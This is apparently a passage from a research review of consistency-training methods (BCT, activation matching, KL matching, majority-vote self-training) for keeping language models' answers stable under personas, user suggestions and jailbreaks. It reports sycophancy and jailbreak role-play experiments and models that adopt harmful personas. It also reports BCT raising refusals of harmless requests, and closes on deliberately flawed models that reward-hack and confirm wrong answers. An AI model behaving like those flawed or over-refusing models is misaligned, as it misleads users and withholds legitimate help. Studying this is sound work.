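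The comparison doesn't quite match the original BCT recipe. The user's suggestion was always wrong, which could have taught the models to avoid whatever the user proposed. They don't seem to have learned this, since they still chose the suggested option about 1 to 7 points more often with the user's comment than without it, but the test included no correct suggestions. Han and colleagues also don't describe mixing ordinary instructions into the fine-tuning data. If they left these out, fine-tuning may have looked more harmful to general abilities than BCT needs to be.

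In one model, gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuning against sycophancy lowered scores by 15 to 35 points on three benchmarks covering science, maths and instruction following, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of their original values.

On-policy training doesn't always preserve abilities so well. The same researchers also trained models to refuse harmful requests disguised as fiction or role-play. After on-policy training, gpt-oss-20b solved 88.4% of maths problems, compared with 90.6% before training and 6.8% after BCT. But Qwen3-8B fell from 80.8% to 59.2% with on-policy training, which is not the "minimal" degradation described in the paper's title. It scored almost as well after BCT, at 57.4%.

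On-policy training also takes longer, because the model has to write new responses throughout. For sycophancy, three on-policy runs took about 48 hours and cost $50, compared with 2.5 hours and $9 for six fine-tuning runs. The cost is small for models of this size but would be larger for bigger ones.

### The same recipe for personas

BCT could be adapted to personas by treating the persona as the cue. A single training pair might look like this:

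- **Clean prompt:** "Does the Moon make its own light?", with no system prompt.
- **Recorded response:** "No. The Moon reflects light from the Sun."
- **Wrapped prompt:** the same question, with "You are a five-year-old" as the system prompt.
- **Training target:** "No. The Moon reflects light from the Sun."

The trainer would repeat this with many questions, choosing one of many personas at random for each. The results on paraphrases suggest also varying the wording of the persona instruction, for instance with "Answer as a small child would" or a longer description of a particular child.

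A persona can imply an answer, although it doesn't state one as a user's suggestion does. A flat-earther's answer about the shape of the Earth is always wrong. If the training set used that persona only for questions a flat-earther would get wrong, the model might learn to reject whatever a flat-earther would say. The training set should therefore also include questions a flat-earther would get right, such as what the capital of France is.

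### What should carry over to personas

The following predictions are inferences from the experiments on user cues and other hints, because nobody has tested this recipe directly.

BCT should help with personas that require a false answer. Rewarding correct answers can't help if the model never gives one in character. BCT instead trains the model on its own response to the clean prompt, which has no persona, so it can learn from a correct answer if it knows the answer by default. BCT should also help when a persona makes the model claim ignorance, as the physically disabled persona often did in 2023, because the response it is trained on attempts the question.

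When a prompt assigns a persona, a trainer can also easily make a clean version by deleting the persona. Some other cues can't be deleted. A multiple-choice question always lists its options in some order, and a user's writing style may reveal their education even if no sentence mentions it.

The position of a developer's persona should also help, since it would usually be in the system prompt, before the question. When Gupta, Zhang and Jin put every training cue before the question, BCT worked much less well on cues that came after the answer options. On Llama, it even made cues at the end of the prompt more influential. A user who ends a message with "now answer as a pirate" might therefore still change the model's verdict. Training with cues in several positions extended the protection to the end of the prompt, although on Llama it halved BCT's effect on cues at the start.

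Losing correct cues matters less for personas than for opinions, because a persona isn't evidence about the answer. If BCT removed the small advantage that some expert personas bring, it would be doing what invariance requires, but users who relied on that advantage would be somewhat worse off.

### What may not carry over

The main difference between a persona and a user's stray remark about the answer to an exam question is that the persona is an instruction. The model can ignore the remark without losing anything. But a developer who writes "You are a five-year-old" wants the persona to affect the model's responses, and BCT trains the model to ignore it.

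In the example above, the model learns to give the right verdict but also to talk like an adult, because any difference from the recorded response, in wording or verdict, increases the penalty. Adding ordinary instructions to the training data may limit this side effect, especially if some of them are role-playing tasks that don't involve facts. But the model would still learn to stop playing the character whenever a factual question comes up.

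Training a model to disregard part of the system prompt might also make it less likely to follow other instructions there. The drop in performance on tasks that require repeating a user's mistakes may be a sign of this problem, although those instructions came from users. A test of BCT on personas should therefore also check whether the model still follows ordinary developer instructions, such as a word limit or a required language.

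Deleting the persona can also delete information that the answer depends on. If only the persona of a British pharmacist indicates which country's melatonin rules apply, the response recorded without it might describe American rules, and BCT would train the model to repeat that response. The trainer would need to put the country in the question itself.

### A model that refuses every persona

The closest experiment supports the worry about losing the character. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that induce a persona without naming it. They gave a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model harmless biographical facts about a person, such as birthplace, hobbies and diet, then asked it questions such as "What is your name?" The 44 figures they used included Hitler, Darth Vader, Marie Curie and Mozart.

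With 32 facts in the prompt, the original model adopted the identity in 93% of tests with harmful figures and 97% with benign ones. Gautam and colleagues then trained it with BCT on 200 pairs, all based on facts about Hitler, mixed with 200 ordinary instructions. Afterwards, the model never adopted any of the 44 identities. Training on Gandhi instead of Hitler had the same effect. The researchers conclude that the model had learned "do not adopt any persona from biographical context".

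This served the researchers' purpose. The original model took on harmful attitudes along with the harmful identities, and BCT stopped that. But the result would not suit a developer who wanted a Mozart character for a music lesson, because the model would no longer say it was Mozart.

The experiment doesn't show that BCT would make a model drop a role assigned in the system prompt, because the persona came from facts that the model could reasonably treat as background, not from an instruction to play someone. The four test questions were about identity and attitudes to power, so they didn't measure factual accuracy. Since all four were also among the 19 questions used in training, the experiment shows that the training transferred to new personas but doesn't show whether it would transfer to new questions.

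The maths experiment by Oh and colleagues, who did put personas in the system prompt, provides weaker evidence. Their fine-tuning on neutral reference answers resembled BCT, except that the answers came from a dataset instead of the model. It made accuracy more even across personas but lowered both mean accuracy and persona consistency. BCT might avoid much of the loss in accuracy because it uses the model's own responses, and GPT-3.5 lost only a point or two when trained that way. It has no similar advantage for persona consistency, because its target responses are just as neutral.

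*Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) also trains a model with a persona to respond as it would without one, but uses this to preserve refusals of harmful requests rather than factual answers.

### Matching the verdict but not the voice

One remedy would be to rewrite each recorded response in the persona's voice while keeping its verdict. For the five-year-old, the target could become "No! The Sun shines on it, like a torch on a ball." When Oh and colleagues tried something similar, accuracy under the worst persona fell below its original level. Rewriting might disrupt short factual answers less than long maths solutions, since they contain less reasoning.

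On-policy training alone wouldn't solve the problem. The student would write its answer as a five-year-old, but the teacher would score each word without the persona in its prompt. It would therefore assign low probability to both "torch on a ball" and a false verdict, and training would discourage both.

The method that Imran and colleagues propose as an alternative to BCT seems more promising. Rate matching consistency training compares only how often the model gives a chosen verdict. The trainer samples many responses to the clean and wrapped prompts, and calculates the share that give this verdict in each case. Let p be the share for the wrapped prompt and p₀ the share for the clean one. Each response to the wrapped prompt then earns a reward of

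−(p − p₀)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the response gives the chosen verdict and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a model is asked whether the Moon makes its own light, and it answers "no" in 95% of its default responses but only 60% of its responses as a five-year-old. Each "no" from the five-year-old then gets a reward of 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14, and every other verdict gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21. Training makes "no" more common in the five-year-old's responses until the two shares match. The reward doesn't depend on the wording, so a "no" explained with a torch and a ball gets as much as one written like an encyclopedia entry.

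Imran and colleagues haven't tried their method with personas. In tests with cues like those in Chua and colleagues' experiment, it reduced the influence of untrained cues as much as BCT did on Llama 3.1 8B and more than BCT did on GPT OSS 20B. It largely preserved the models' tendency to mention untrained cues, which suggests that it does leave the rest of the response alone. It needed only 64 training questions, but the trainer had to sample 128 responses to each version of each question, or 16,384 in total.

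For personas, this could work like the persona-mixed reinforcement learning described earlier, but without an answer key. The model might still lose the persona's voice, since it isn't rewarded for keeping it. Plain reinforcement learning on maths made a model slightly worse at staying in character. The trainer would also need a reliable way to identify the verdict when the model answers as a child or a pirate.

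Here too, training without an answer key can make a persona less accurate. If a biologist persona gave the right answer 80% of the time and the default model only 60%, rate matching would reward the biologist's wrong answers until its accuracy fell to 60%. BCT has the same flaw because it also treats the default response as the standard. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns that if the default model is misaligned, the training may make it worse.

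## Can the match be enforced on internal states or probabilities?

BCT penalises any difference from the recorded response, in wording as well as verdict. A trainer can instead match the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, or the activations from which it computes them. The evidence is better for activation matching, which made most models about as resistant to a user's wrong suggestions as BCT did in the main comparison.

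No published experiment seems to have tried either approach on factual answers under assigned personas. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment on personas that a model picks up from biographical facts in the prompt. BCT removed every persona, including harmless ones, while two of the methods that work on internal states left about half of them in place.

### Matching probabilities

Suppose a model asked whether the Moon makes its own light says "no" with probability 0.9 and "yes" with probability 0.1. As a five-year-old, it says "no" with probability 0.6 and "yes" with probability 0.4. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also appeared in the penalty for BCT, measures how far apart these are. If c(v) is the probability of verdict v on the clean prompt and q(v) is its probability under the persona, then

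KL(c ‖ q) = Σ c(v) · ln(c(v) / q(v)).

The sum here is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.23 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

Training to reduce this number raises the five-year-old's probability of "no" to 0.9 and no further, so the persona becomes as unsure as the default model. BCT has the same target on average, but each recorded response shows only one verdict. If the trainer records a single "no" for this question, BCT pushes the persona towards certainty. The rate matching method of Imran and colleagues also stops when the shares of each verdict are equal, but it has to estimate those shares from many sampled responses. When the verdict is a single word, a trainer using KL can read the probabilities directly.

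The clean prompt has to act as a fixed teacher. Otherwise, training could close the gap by making the default answer worse, for instance by moving both sets of probabilities to (0.75, 0.25). *Disentangling Intent from Role*, which uses KL matching to keep refusals of harmful requests the same under every persona, guards against this with a stop-gradient. The stop-gradient treats the teacher's output as a constant when computing weight updates. The teacher's answers can still shift as the weights change, because the teacher and the student are the same network. A frozen copy of the original model would avoid that.

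*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) compares different wordings of the same task, where no wording is an obvious teacher for the others. One of its methods therefore uses a symmetric measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over every pair of wordings. With personas, a symmetric measure would train the physicist towards the five-year-old's mistakes as well as the five-year-old towards the physicist's right answers. The default model may be wrong too, but it is a better reference than an average of the personas.

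Swapping the two distributions in the formula also changes the result, from 0.23 to 0.31 nats in the Moon example. KL(c ‖ q) mainly penalises the persona for neglecting what the default model would say, while KL(q ‖ c) mainly penalises it for saying what the default model wouldn't. *Disentangling Intent from Role* uses KL(c ‖ q), on the grounds that KL(q ‖ c) can make a model settle on one likely safe response and lose the rest. The on-policy training of Han and colleagues in effect uses KL(q ‖ c), since it scores responses that the student writes.

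*Disentangling Intent from Role* adds two other losses, one that favours safe responses over harmful ones and one that preserves ordinary abilities. KL matching alone makes behaviour consistent but doesn't specify which behaviour is right.

There is a little evidence that a KL loss can make a model more consistent when training it to copy text doesn't. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), a model played twenty questions and had to stick to a target it never stated. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 14B with the usual loss on text didn't make it more consistent, but fine-tuning with KL alone did. Combining the two losses gave a result in between. The game involved no personas or factual disputes, so we can infer little from it about how much KL would help with factual judgments across personas.

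### Which words should the match cover?

The Moon example compares only two verdicts. A real response contains many words, and applying KL to all of them causes the same problem as BCT. Suppose a five-year-old's answer is 50 tokens long, and at each token the child's wording differs from the default model's by 1 nat. The 0.23 nats from the verdict would be less than half a percent of the total penalty, so training would mostly teach the model to stop sounding like a child.

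A smaller average penalty also doesn't guarantee a more stable verdict. In theory, the divergence between verdicts can't exceed the divergence between whole responses, as long as the same rule extracts the verdict from both. But *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026), which trains models that handle images as well as text, explains that this guarantee doesn't cover its own penalty, which is a per-token average. The paper leaves open whether lowering that average brings the final answers closer together.

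*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) suggests a way around this. It trains AI agents to make the same choices when their tools have different names. The KL penalty applies only where the model chooses a tool or decides to answer without one, and it compares only the probabilities of those options. The penalty does not constrain the rest of the response.

For a persona, the equivalent would be to have the model end its response with "Answer:" and compare only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at that point. Mentioning a torch and a ball in the explanation would then not be penalized. But the persona can still affect the verdict through the reasoning. If the model, as the five-year-old, has already written that the Moon is a big lamp, "yes" follows naturally, and a penalty on the last word alone might teach the model to contradict its own explanation. Asking for the verdict first would avoid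 this, but the model would lose any accuracy it gains by reasoning before it answers.

### Matching activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model's internal state instead of its output. It uses the residual stream, the running record that each layer of the model reads from and adds to. For each pair of prompts, the loss is

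L = average over l and t of ‖h_{l,t}(w; θ) − sg[h_{l,t}(x; θ₀)]‖².

Here, h_{l,t} is the list of activations at layer l and token t, w is the wrapped prompt and x is the clean one. The current weights are θ, the original weights are θ₀, and sg is the stop-gradient. The double bars measure distance. If two activations were 1 and 2 on the clean prompt and 1.5 and 1 on the wrapped one, they would add 0.5² + 1² = 1.25 to the sum. Because the target comes from the original weights, it doesn't change during training.

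ACT needs only the two prompts and no response. The wrapped prompt is longer, so ACT also needs a rule for which tokens to compare. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match every position, training became unstable, so they used only the longest stretch of identical text at the end of both prompts. This stretch is short if the cue comes last.

This rule should work well for a persona assigned in the system prompt, though that is an inference and not a tested result. The persona comes before the question, so the whole question is shared text. ACT would train the model to process "Does the Moon make its own light?" the same way after "You are a five-year-old" as it does with nothing before the question. If a user instead added "now answer as a pirate" after the question, there would be almost nothing to compare.

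The loss also constrains the start of a response more directly than the rest. If the activations at the last token of the prompt matched perfectly, the probabilities for the first word of the response would match too, so a model that begins with its verdict would give the same one. But ACT doesn't constrain the activations for the persona text, and the model can still draw on that text as it continues to write. It might therefore keep the child's voice after the opening "No", and the persona could also change a verdict that comes at the end of a long explanation.

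Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could work in principle. They gave Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. As the model ran, they replaced its activations with those from the same question without the suggestion, a technique called activation patching. This raised the rate at which the model avoided the suggested answer from 49% to 86%. Patching a single layer raised it only to 65%, so the suggestion's influence wasn't confined to one layer.

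### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues then trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini's step-by-step thinking turned off. In each training pair, the wrapped prompt said that the user liked a particular wrong answer. The tests used MMLU questions.

Besides ACT and BCT, they tried fine-tuning on old responses that GPT-3.5 had written for the original BCT experiment. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion and, in brackets, its accuracy on questions without a suggestion, both as percentages.

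| Model | Original | ACT | BCT | Old responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 (61.0) | 64.0 (58.6) | 61.7 (61.6) | 61.8 (52.8) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 (76.9) | 82.4 (77.7) | 80.0 (78.7) | 70.3 (77.3) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 (65.9) | 73.3 (66.5) | 74.0 (66.0) | 64.0 (65.3) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 (81.4) | 80.1 (83.3) | 79.5 (82.3) | 73.0 (79.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 (90.3) | 86.7 (87.8) | 89.2 (89.1) | 81.4 (66.4) |

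On the Gemma models, ACT and BCT both helped by 10 to 15 points, and neither was clearly better. Irpan and colleagues conclude that the two perform equally well on sycophancy. The Gemma results support this, but it overstates ACT's performance on Gemini, where BCT gained 3 points, while ACT gained less than 1 and lowered accuracy by 2.5. Gemini had less room to improve, but it is also the model most like those people use.

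ACT also fell well short of patching on Gemma 2 2B, which reached 64% after training and 86% when the researchers put the clean activations in by hand. Training therefore captured less than half of the possible gain. Every suggestion in the test was wrong, so the figures don't show whether the models became too reluctant to accept correct ones.

Fine-tuning Gemini on the old responses, which came from the much weaker GPT-3.5, cut its accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4% and made it more sycophantic, so it matters whether the model supplies its own targets. But when Irpan and colleagues took targets from the previous generation of Gemma or Gemini in a separate experiment on refusals, the results were mixed, and some of the models did better than with BCT. A recent model of similar ability may be good enough to supply the targets.

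### Helpfulness and voice

That separate experiment trained the models to resist jailbreaks, and BCT was more effective than ACT on every model. However, BCT also made models refuse more harmless requests. Gemini originally answered 98% of one set of 105 harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 73% after BCT and 95% after ACT. On the Gemma models, BCT lowered the rate by 3 to 8 points, while ACT changed it by 2 or 3 points, usually upwards. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would solve the problem, which seems likely, but they didn't test it.

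Many of the wrapped prompts in this experiment asked for role-play, so the responses also offer some evidence of how training affects a character's voice. One prompt told Gemini to play a boastful contributor to a question-and-answer website and explain how to extract an ingredient for an illegal drug. After BCT, the model dropped the role and gave a standard refusal. After ACT, it opened with "Alright, pay attention, folks" and spent the rest of the answer explaining, in character, why nobody should try this.

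The ACT response is close to what persona invariance requires, because the model stays in character without changing its decision. It also fits the idea that a model trained with ACT can still use the persona text after the first few words. Irpan and colleagues report that such responses were more common after ACT than after BCT, but give no count. In their other example, the ACT and BCT models both refused without playing the character.

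### Do the methods change the model in the same way?

ACT and BCT reach similar scores on sycophancy but change the model in different ways. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B. During BCT, the activations on the clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart, even though the model's answers became more alike. During ACT, the loss that BCT minimises hardly fell.

Gautam and colleagues repeated this comparison and added two methods that match other parts of the network. Each layer of a language model has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the activations inside the MLP by the angle between them, ignoring their overall size. Attention consistency training (AttCT) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how strongly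 each token attends to the others. In principle, AttCT should penalise a model whose attention shifts from the question to the words "five-year-old".

Gautam and colleagues measured the average change each method made to the activations of Gemma 3 4B on prompts with a user's suggestion. In the middle of the network, the changes made by ACT, MLPCT and AttCT had an average similarity of about 0.75 to 0.79, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between BCT and the other three was near zero there and negative in some deeper layers. So the three internal methods are probably variants of one solution, while BCT is a different one.

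Combining methods added little in two studies. Irpan and colleagues tried ACT and BCT together on Gemini's refusals and got about the same result as with BCT alone. Gautam and colleagues combined pairs of internal methods to reduce sycophancy, but a pair rarely outperformed the better of its two methods.

The two studies differ on how well BCT works. Gautam and colleagues found that, averaged over five models, AttCT removed 98% of the bias towards a user's suggestion on one test, ACT 96%, MLPCT 81% and BCT only 22%. On Qwen3-8B, BCT slightly increased the bias. One possible reason for the difference is that Irpan and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method, while Gautam and colleagues describe no such search for this comparison. BCT may have needed stronger training. Still, the result suggests that BCT's success depends on how the trainer sets it up.

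None of the four methods reduced sycophancy much on a different benchmark, which measures whether a model agrees with the user on questions about politics, philosophy and language research. Agreement fell from about 90% to between roughly 80% and 84%, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. The training had taught the models to ignore a suggested option on a multiple-choice question, and this carried over poorly to prompts that revealed the user's views in other ways.

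### Personas that come from facts in the prompt

Gautam and colleagues also tried the three internal methods on the personas described earlier, which a model picks up from biographical facts. The table compares these methods with BCT when the prompt contained 32 facts. "Identity" is how often the model spoke as the figure. "Safety" is the score, from 0 to 100, that another model gave the first model's answers to two questions about power.

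| Training | Harmful figures: identity (%) | Harmful figures: safety | Benign figures: identity (%) | Benign figures: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 11 | 97 | 90 |
| BCT | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| MLPCT | 0 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| ACT | 39 | 69 | 49 | 96 |
| AttCT | 49 | 49 | 52 | 98 |

Gautam and colleagues rate BCT best because it suppressed every harmful persona and still gave safe answers when the facts were about someone benign. But a developer who wants both a persona and stable judgments would want high scores in all four columns, and no method achieved that. MLPCT removed the benign personas as completely as BCT did. ACT and AttCT kept about half of the benign personas, but they also kept many of the harmful ones and some of their attitudes.

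MLPCT's low score for benign figures is hard to interpret because it was exactly 60 for all 20 of them, and the score for all 24 harmful figures was exactly 100. Gautam and colleagues say the model lost the ability to engage constructively with biographical facts, but scores this uniform look more like a stock response, or a quirk of the scoring, than a gradual loss of ability.

ACT worked inconsistently across personas. It stopped the model from identifying as Hitler, Saddam Hussein or Gaddafi, but the model still claimed to be Attila the Hun in every test. Gautam and colleagues suggest that ACT responds to ideological content in the facts, but that doesn't explain why the model also stopped identifying as Darwin and Pythagoras.

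Some individual results suggest that a model can keep a character while changing its judgment, which the averages can't show. After AttCT, the model said it was Rasputin in all six identity tests, just as it had before, while its safety score rose from 33 to 96. But it identified as Hitler slightly more often than before, and its safety score for that figure reached only 17. There were so few answers for each figure that the Rasputin result may be luck, and it concerns values rather than facts.

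### Training for calm

In another experiment, members of the same team tested whether consistency training on a quite different cue would also make a model resist personas. In *Gemma Gets Help* (2026), Shah worked on a problem with Gemma 3 27B, which produces increasingly distressed text when a user keeps telling it that its answer is wrong. Shah used BCT with a whole conversation as the cue, training on 1,868 pairs. Each wrapped prompt was a conversation full of rejections, and the target was a calm response, usually the one the model gave when asked the question once.

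The training almost eliminated the distressed responses, and some of the benefit carried over to personas. Shah put ten facts about one of five figures, including Hitler, Mao and Genghis Khan, before a question and scored how closely the model kept to its normal values. The average score rose from 52.5 to 60.7 out of 100. Gautam and colleagues later reported a similar rise, from 52.6 to 62.5, but found that two thirds of it came from the Hitler persona and that the score for Mao fell.

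The two reports conflict on what happened when the facts came after the question. Shah found no significant change, while Gautam and colleagues found a drop from 77.8 to 48.0, with every figure worsening by at least 22 points. Ordinary instruction training, their control, accounted for about a third of that drop. They suggest that the model had learned to cooperate calmly with whatever the user asked, including role-play. The later figures are more detailed, so they are more convincing, but the disagreement is unexplained. At the least, a test of persona invariance should put the persona both before and after the question.

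Other apparent benefits also need to be compared with a control. After the training for calm, the model resisted a user's wrong suggestions 71% of the time, up from 65%. The control training raised the figure to 74%, partly by teaching the model to give its answer in a readable format, so the gain from training for calm may not reflect transfer from one cue to another. The effect on harmful requests is more convincing. Refusals rose from 49% to 87%, compared with 65% for the control. Elsewhere, Gautam and colleagues label the same 49% and 87% as the rate of successful attacks, and argue from this that training for calm makes a model less safe. Shah's report and the detailed results from Gautam and colleagues both present the figures as refusals, which is probably correct.

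ACT, MLPCT and AttCT did not make the model calmer. In everyday conversations, the share of distressed responses after 20 rejections rose from 62% to between 85% and 90%. Gautam and colleagues explain that these methods need a clean counterpart for each token they match. A clean prompt containing only the question has no counterpart for the model's earlier answers or the user's complaints.

This could also limit activation matching for personas. A single question after "You are a five-year-old" has an exact counterpart without the persona, but the tenth question in a long conversation doesn't, because the model's previous nine answers are in a child's voice and would have been different without it. If a trainer deleted the persona and kept those answers, the prompt would still contain the character. Replacing them with default answers would remove the character but leave little shared text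 besides the final question. The clean internal state that ACT needs as a target is therefore hardest to define in long role-play, where Lampinen and colleagues saw a model's internal representations of facts reverse.

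## What if the answer the model agrees on is wrong?

BCT and ACT use the model's default answer as the standard for every persona. Other methods use the answer a model gives most often across repeated samples or different versions of a prompt. Both standards come from the model itself, so if the answer is wrong, training can make the model give that wrong answer more consistently.

The harm from training a model to agree on a wrong answer depends on the kind of mistake. Training a model on its own most common answers works surprisingly well when its errors are scattered, but can backfire when they follow a pattern. In a large experiment on deliberately flawed models, consistency training reduced some flaws but increased sycophancy. These studies mostly involve repeated samples, rewordings or user cues. None trains a model to keep its factual answers the same under assigned personas, so applying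 their results to personas is an inference.

### Using the most common answer as the target

Elazar and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models often completed the same fact differently when its wording changed, and they trained a model to be more consistent. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues did this without using correct answers, by training a model to assign similar probabilities under different wordings of a prompt. In the same year, Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which involves no training. The model reasons through a question several times, and the most common final answer is chosen.

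*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority vote among a model's own answers as a training target. The model answers 4 to 15 wordings of each question. If more than half of the answers agree, training pushes the model to give that answer to every wording, and moves its less confident predictions towards its more confident ones. Training skips questions with no majority answer.

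On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this raised agreement between wordings by an average of 11.6 points across 11 datasets. It raised F1, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and misses, by 8.9 points. But on the three datasets where the majority answer was least reliable, agreement rose by 1 to 4 points while F1 stayed flat or fell slightly.

For personas, the equivalent would be to ask a question under many personas and train the model to give the most common verdict under all of them. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should train for self-consistency in general, including factual consistency. In its example, a model that learns Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should also reject the claim that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. This is a stricter requirement than persona invariance, because answers to different questions have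 to be consistent with each other.

Pres and colleagues add a consistency score to an ordinary training objective. The score could be 0 when two responses agree on the facts and −1 when they don't. A model that said "I can't be sure" to everything would get a perfect consistency score, so they recommend combining consistency with right answers or other rewards, or limiting how far training can move the model from its starting point. Limiting movement prevents the model from collapsing into the same reply to everything, but it doesn't correct an answer that was wrong to begin with.

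### When does a majority help?

Suppose five personas answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

If five personas each have a 0.7 chance of being right, independently of one another, their majority vote is right with probability 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309, or about 84%, which is better than any single persona. If each has a 0.4 chance, the sum is 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230, or about 32%, which is worse than a single persona. Adding personas makes both effects stronger. With 101 of them, the vote would almost always be right at 0.7 but would be right only about 2% of the time at 0.4.

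Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways in which such a vote can fail. The sample may be unlucky, so that its majority differs from the answer the model would give most often in the long run. The probability of this is at most

e^(−2m(p − ½)²),

where m is the number of votes, so it shrinks quickly as m grows. Or the model's long-run favourite may itself be wrong, and then more votes only make the wrong answer more certain to win. Without outside information, a trainer usually can't tell a confident wrong majority from a confident right one.

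Voting can tolerate more errors when a question has many possible answers. If a model gives the right answer to a maths problem 40% of the time and spreads its errors over six wrong answers at 10% each, the right answer will usually get the most votes. On a yes-or-no question, every error is a vote for the same wrong answer, so with the same 40% accuracy the wrong answer will usually win.

### Personas share their mistakes

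The 84% figure depends on the personas making their mistakes independently. This is unlikely, since the same network, trained on the same text, plays all of them.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured how correlated errors were among three personas, a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, who debated whether evidence supported a claim. A correlation of 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated, and 1 that they always failed together. Overall, the correlations were 0.52 between the skeptic and the advocate, 0.65 between the skeptic and the expert, and 0.86 between the advocate and the expert. The debate may have raised these figures if the personas influenced one another. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), where personas judged how similar stories were, the average correlations were lower, at 0.39 for one set of personas and 0.46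 for another, and the first set gained more from voting.

A simple model shows how much correlated errors weaken the vote. Suppose each of the five personas is right 70% of the time, and that they all give the same answer with probability c and answer independently otherwise. The correlation between their errors is then c, and the vote is right with probability 0.7c + 0.837(1 − c). At c = 0.67, the average of the three debate figures, the vote is right 74% of the time, compared with 84% if the personas always answered independently, so most of the gain from voting is lost.

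The loss can also be expressed as the number of independent voters a group is equivalent to. For n voters whose errors have an average correlation of r, a standard formula gives this number as n / (1 + (n − 1)r). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten language models that judged other models' work, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, five personas with a correlation of 0.67 are equivalent to only 1.4 independent voters.

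Using different models instead of different personas helps, but different models can still share errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement across models identified right answers better than a vote among one model's samples, because the models' errors were less alike. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

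### What happens when a model trains on its own votes?

Despite these problems, training on majority votes often works. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers each question many times and earns a reward whenever its answer matches the most common one. *CoRE* (2026), which refines this method, found that the plain version raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points across 42 model-benchmark pairs.

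*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Each training step combines the adjustments from many questions into a single change to the model's weights. In their measurements, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong label therefore does little damage by itself, but wrong labels cause trouble when they all push the model in the same direction.

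They tested this by corrupting the labels on maths problems and comparing the resulting update with the one from correct labels. On their scale, 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. With 20% of the labels wrong at random, the estimate stayed at about 1. When they corrupted a similar share using a rule based on response length, it fell to 0.29, and at about 30% it fell to −0.13. The errors from majority voting behaved like random ones, and its estimate was also about 1.

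In a full training run on Qwen3-4B-Base, majority-vote rewards corrected some wrong majorities. Of 66 hard problems on which the model's most common answer had been wrong, 13 had a correct majority afterwards, although none was in the training data. On a wider set of maths problems, majority-vote rewards raised the share with a correct majority from 74.7% to 77.2%, while rewards based on correct labels raised it to 84.5%.

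Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail where errors are shared across many questions, as with widespread misconceptions. If a model confuses two rivers in one persona and two chemicals in another, the errors may cancel out during training. But if most of its personas avoid maths or repeat the same stereotype, training on the vote would reinforce those shared errors.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong answer can win the vote, become more common through training, and then win the next vote by a larger margin. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) documents an extreme case in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer "1" to nearly everything. Its reward rose because its answers always agreed, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose correct answer was 1. Such a model would probably give the same verdict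 under any persona.

### Consistency training on flawed models

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, by Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute, tested what happens when the model has a known flaw before consistency training begins. The researchers fine-tuned seven open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to produce 108 flawed ones. Each had one of four flaws:

- **Reward hacking:** exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that passes only the known tests.
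- **Emergent misalignment:** broadly harmful behaviour, which they induced with risky financial advice.
- **Spurious correlation:** relying on an irrelevant clue, such as assuming that a restaurant review is positive because it mentions the ambiance.
- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.

It took only about 20 examples to produce the sycophantic models. In each, a user correctly worked out the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed the answer. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too.

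Besides ACT and BCT, the researchers tried five methods that generate responses for the model to train on:

- *Self-confidence* keeps whichever of three responses the model found most probable.
- *Diverse decoding* generates responses in three different ways and has a separate model pick one.
- *Multi-view consistency* keeps an answer only if it agrees with the one the model gives when reasoning step by step or when using a structured format.
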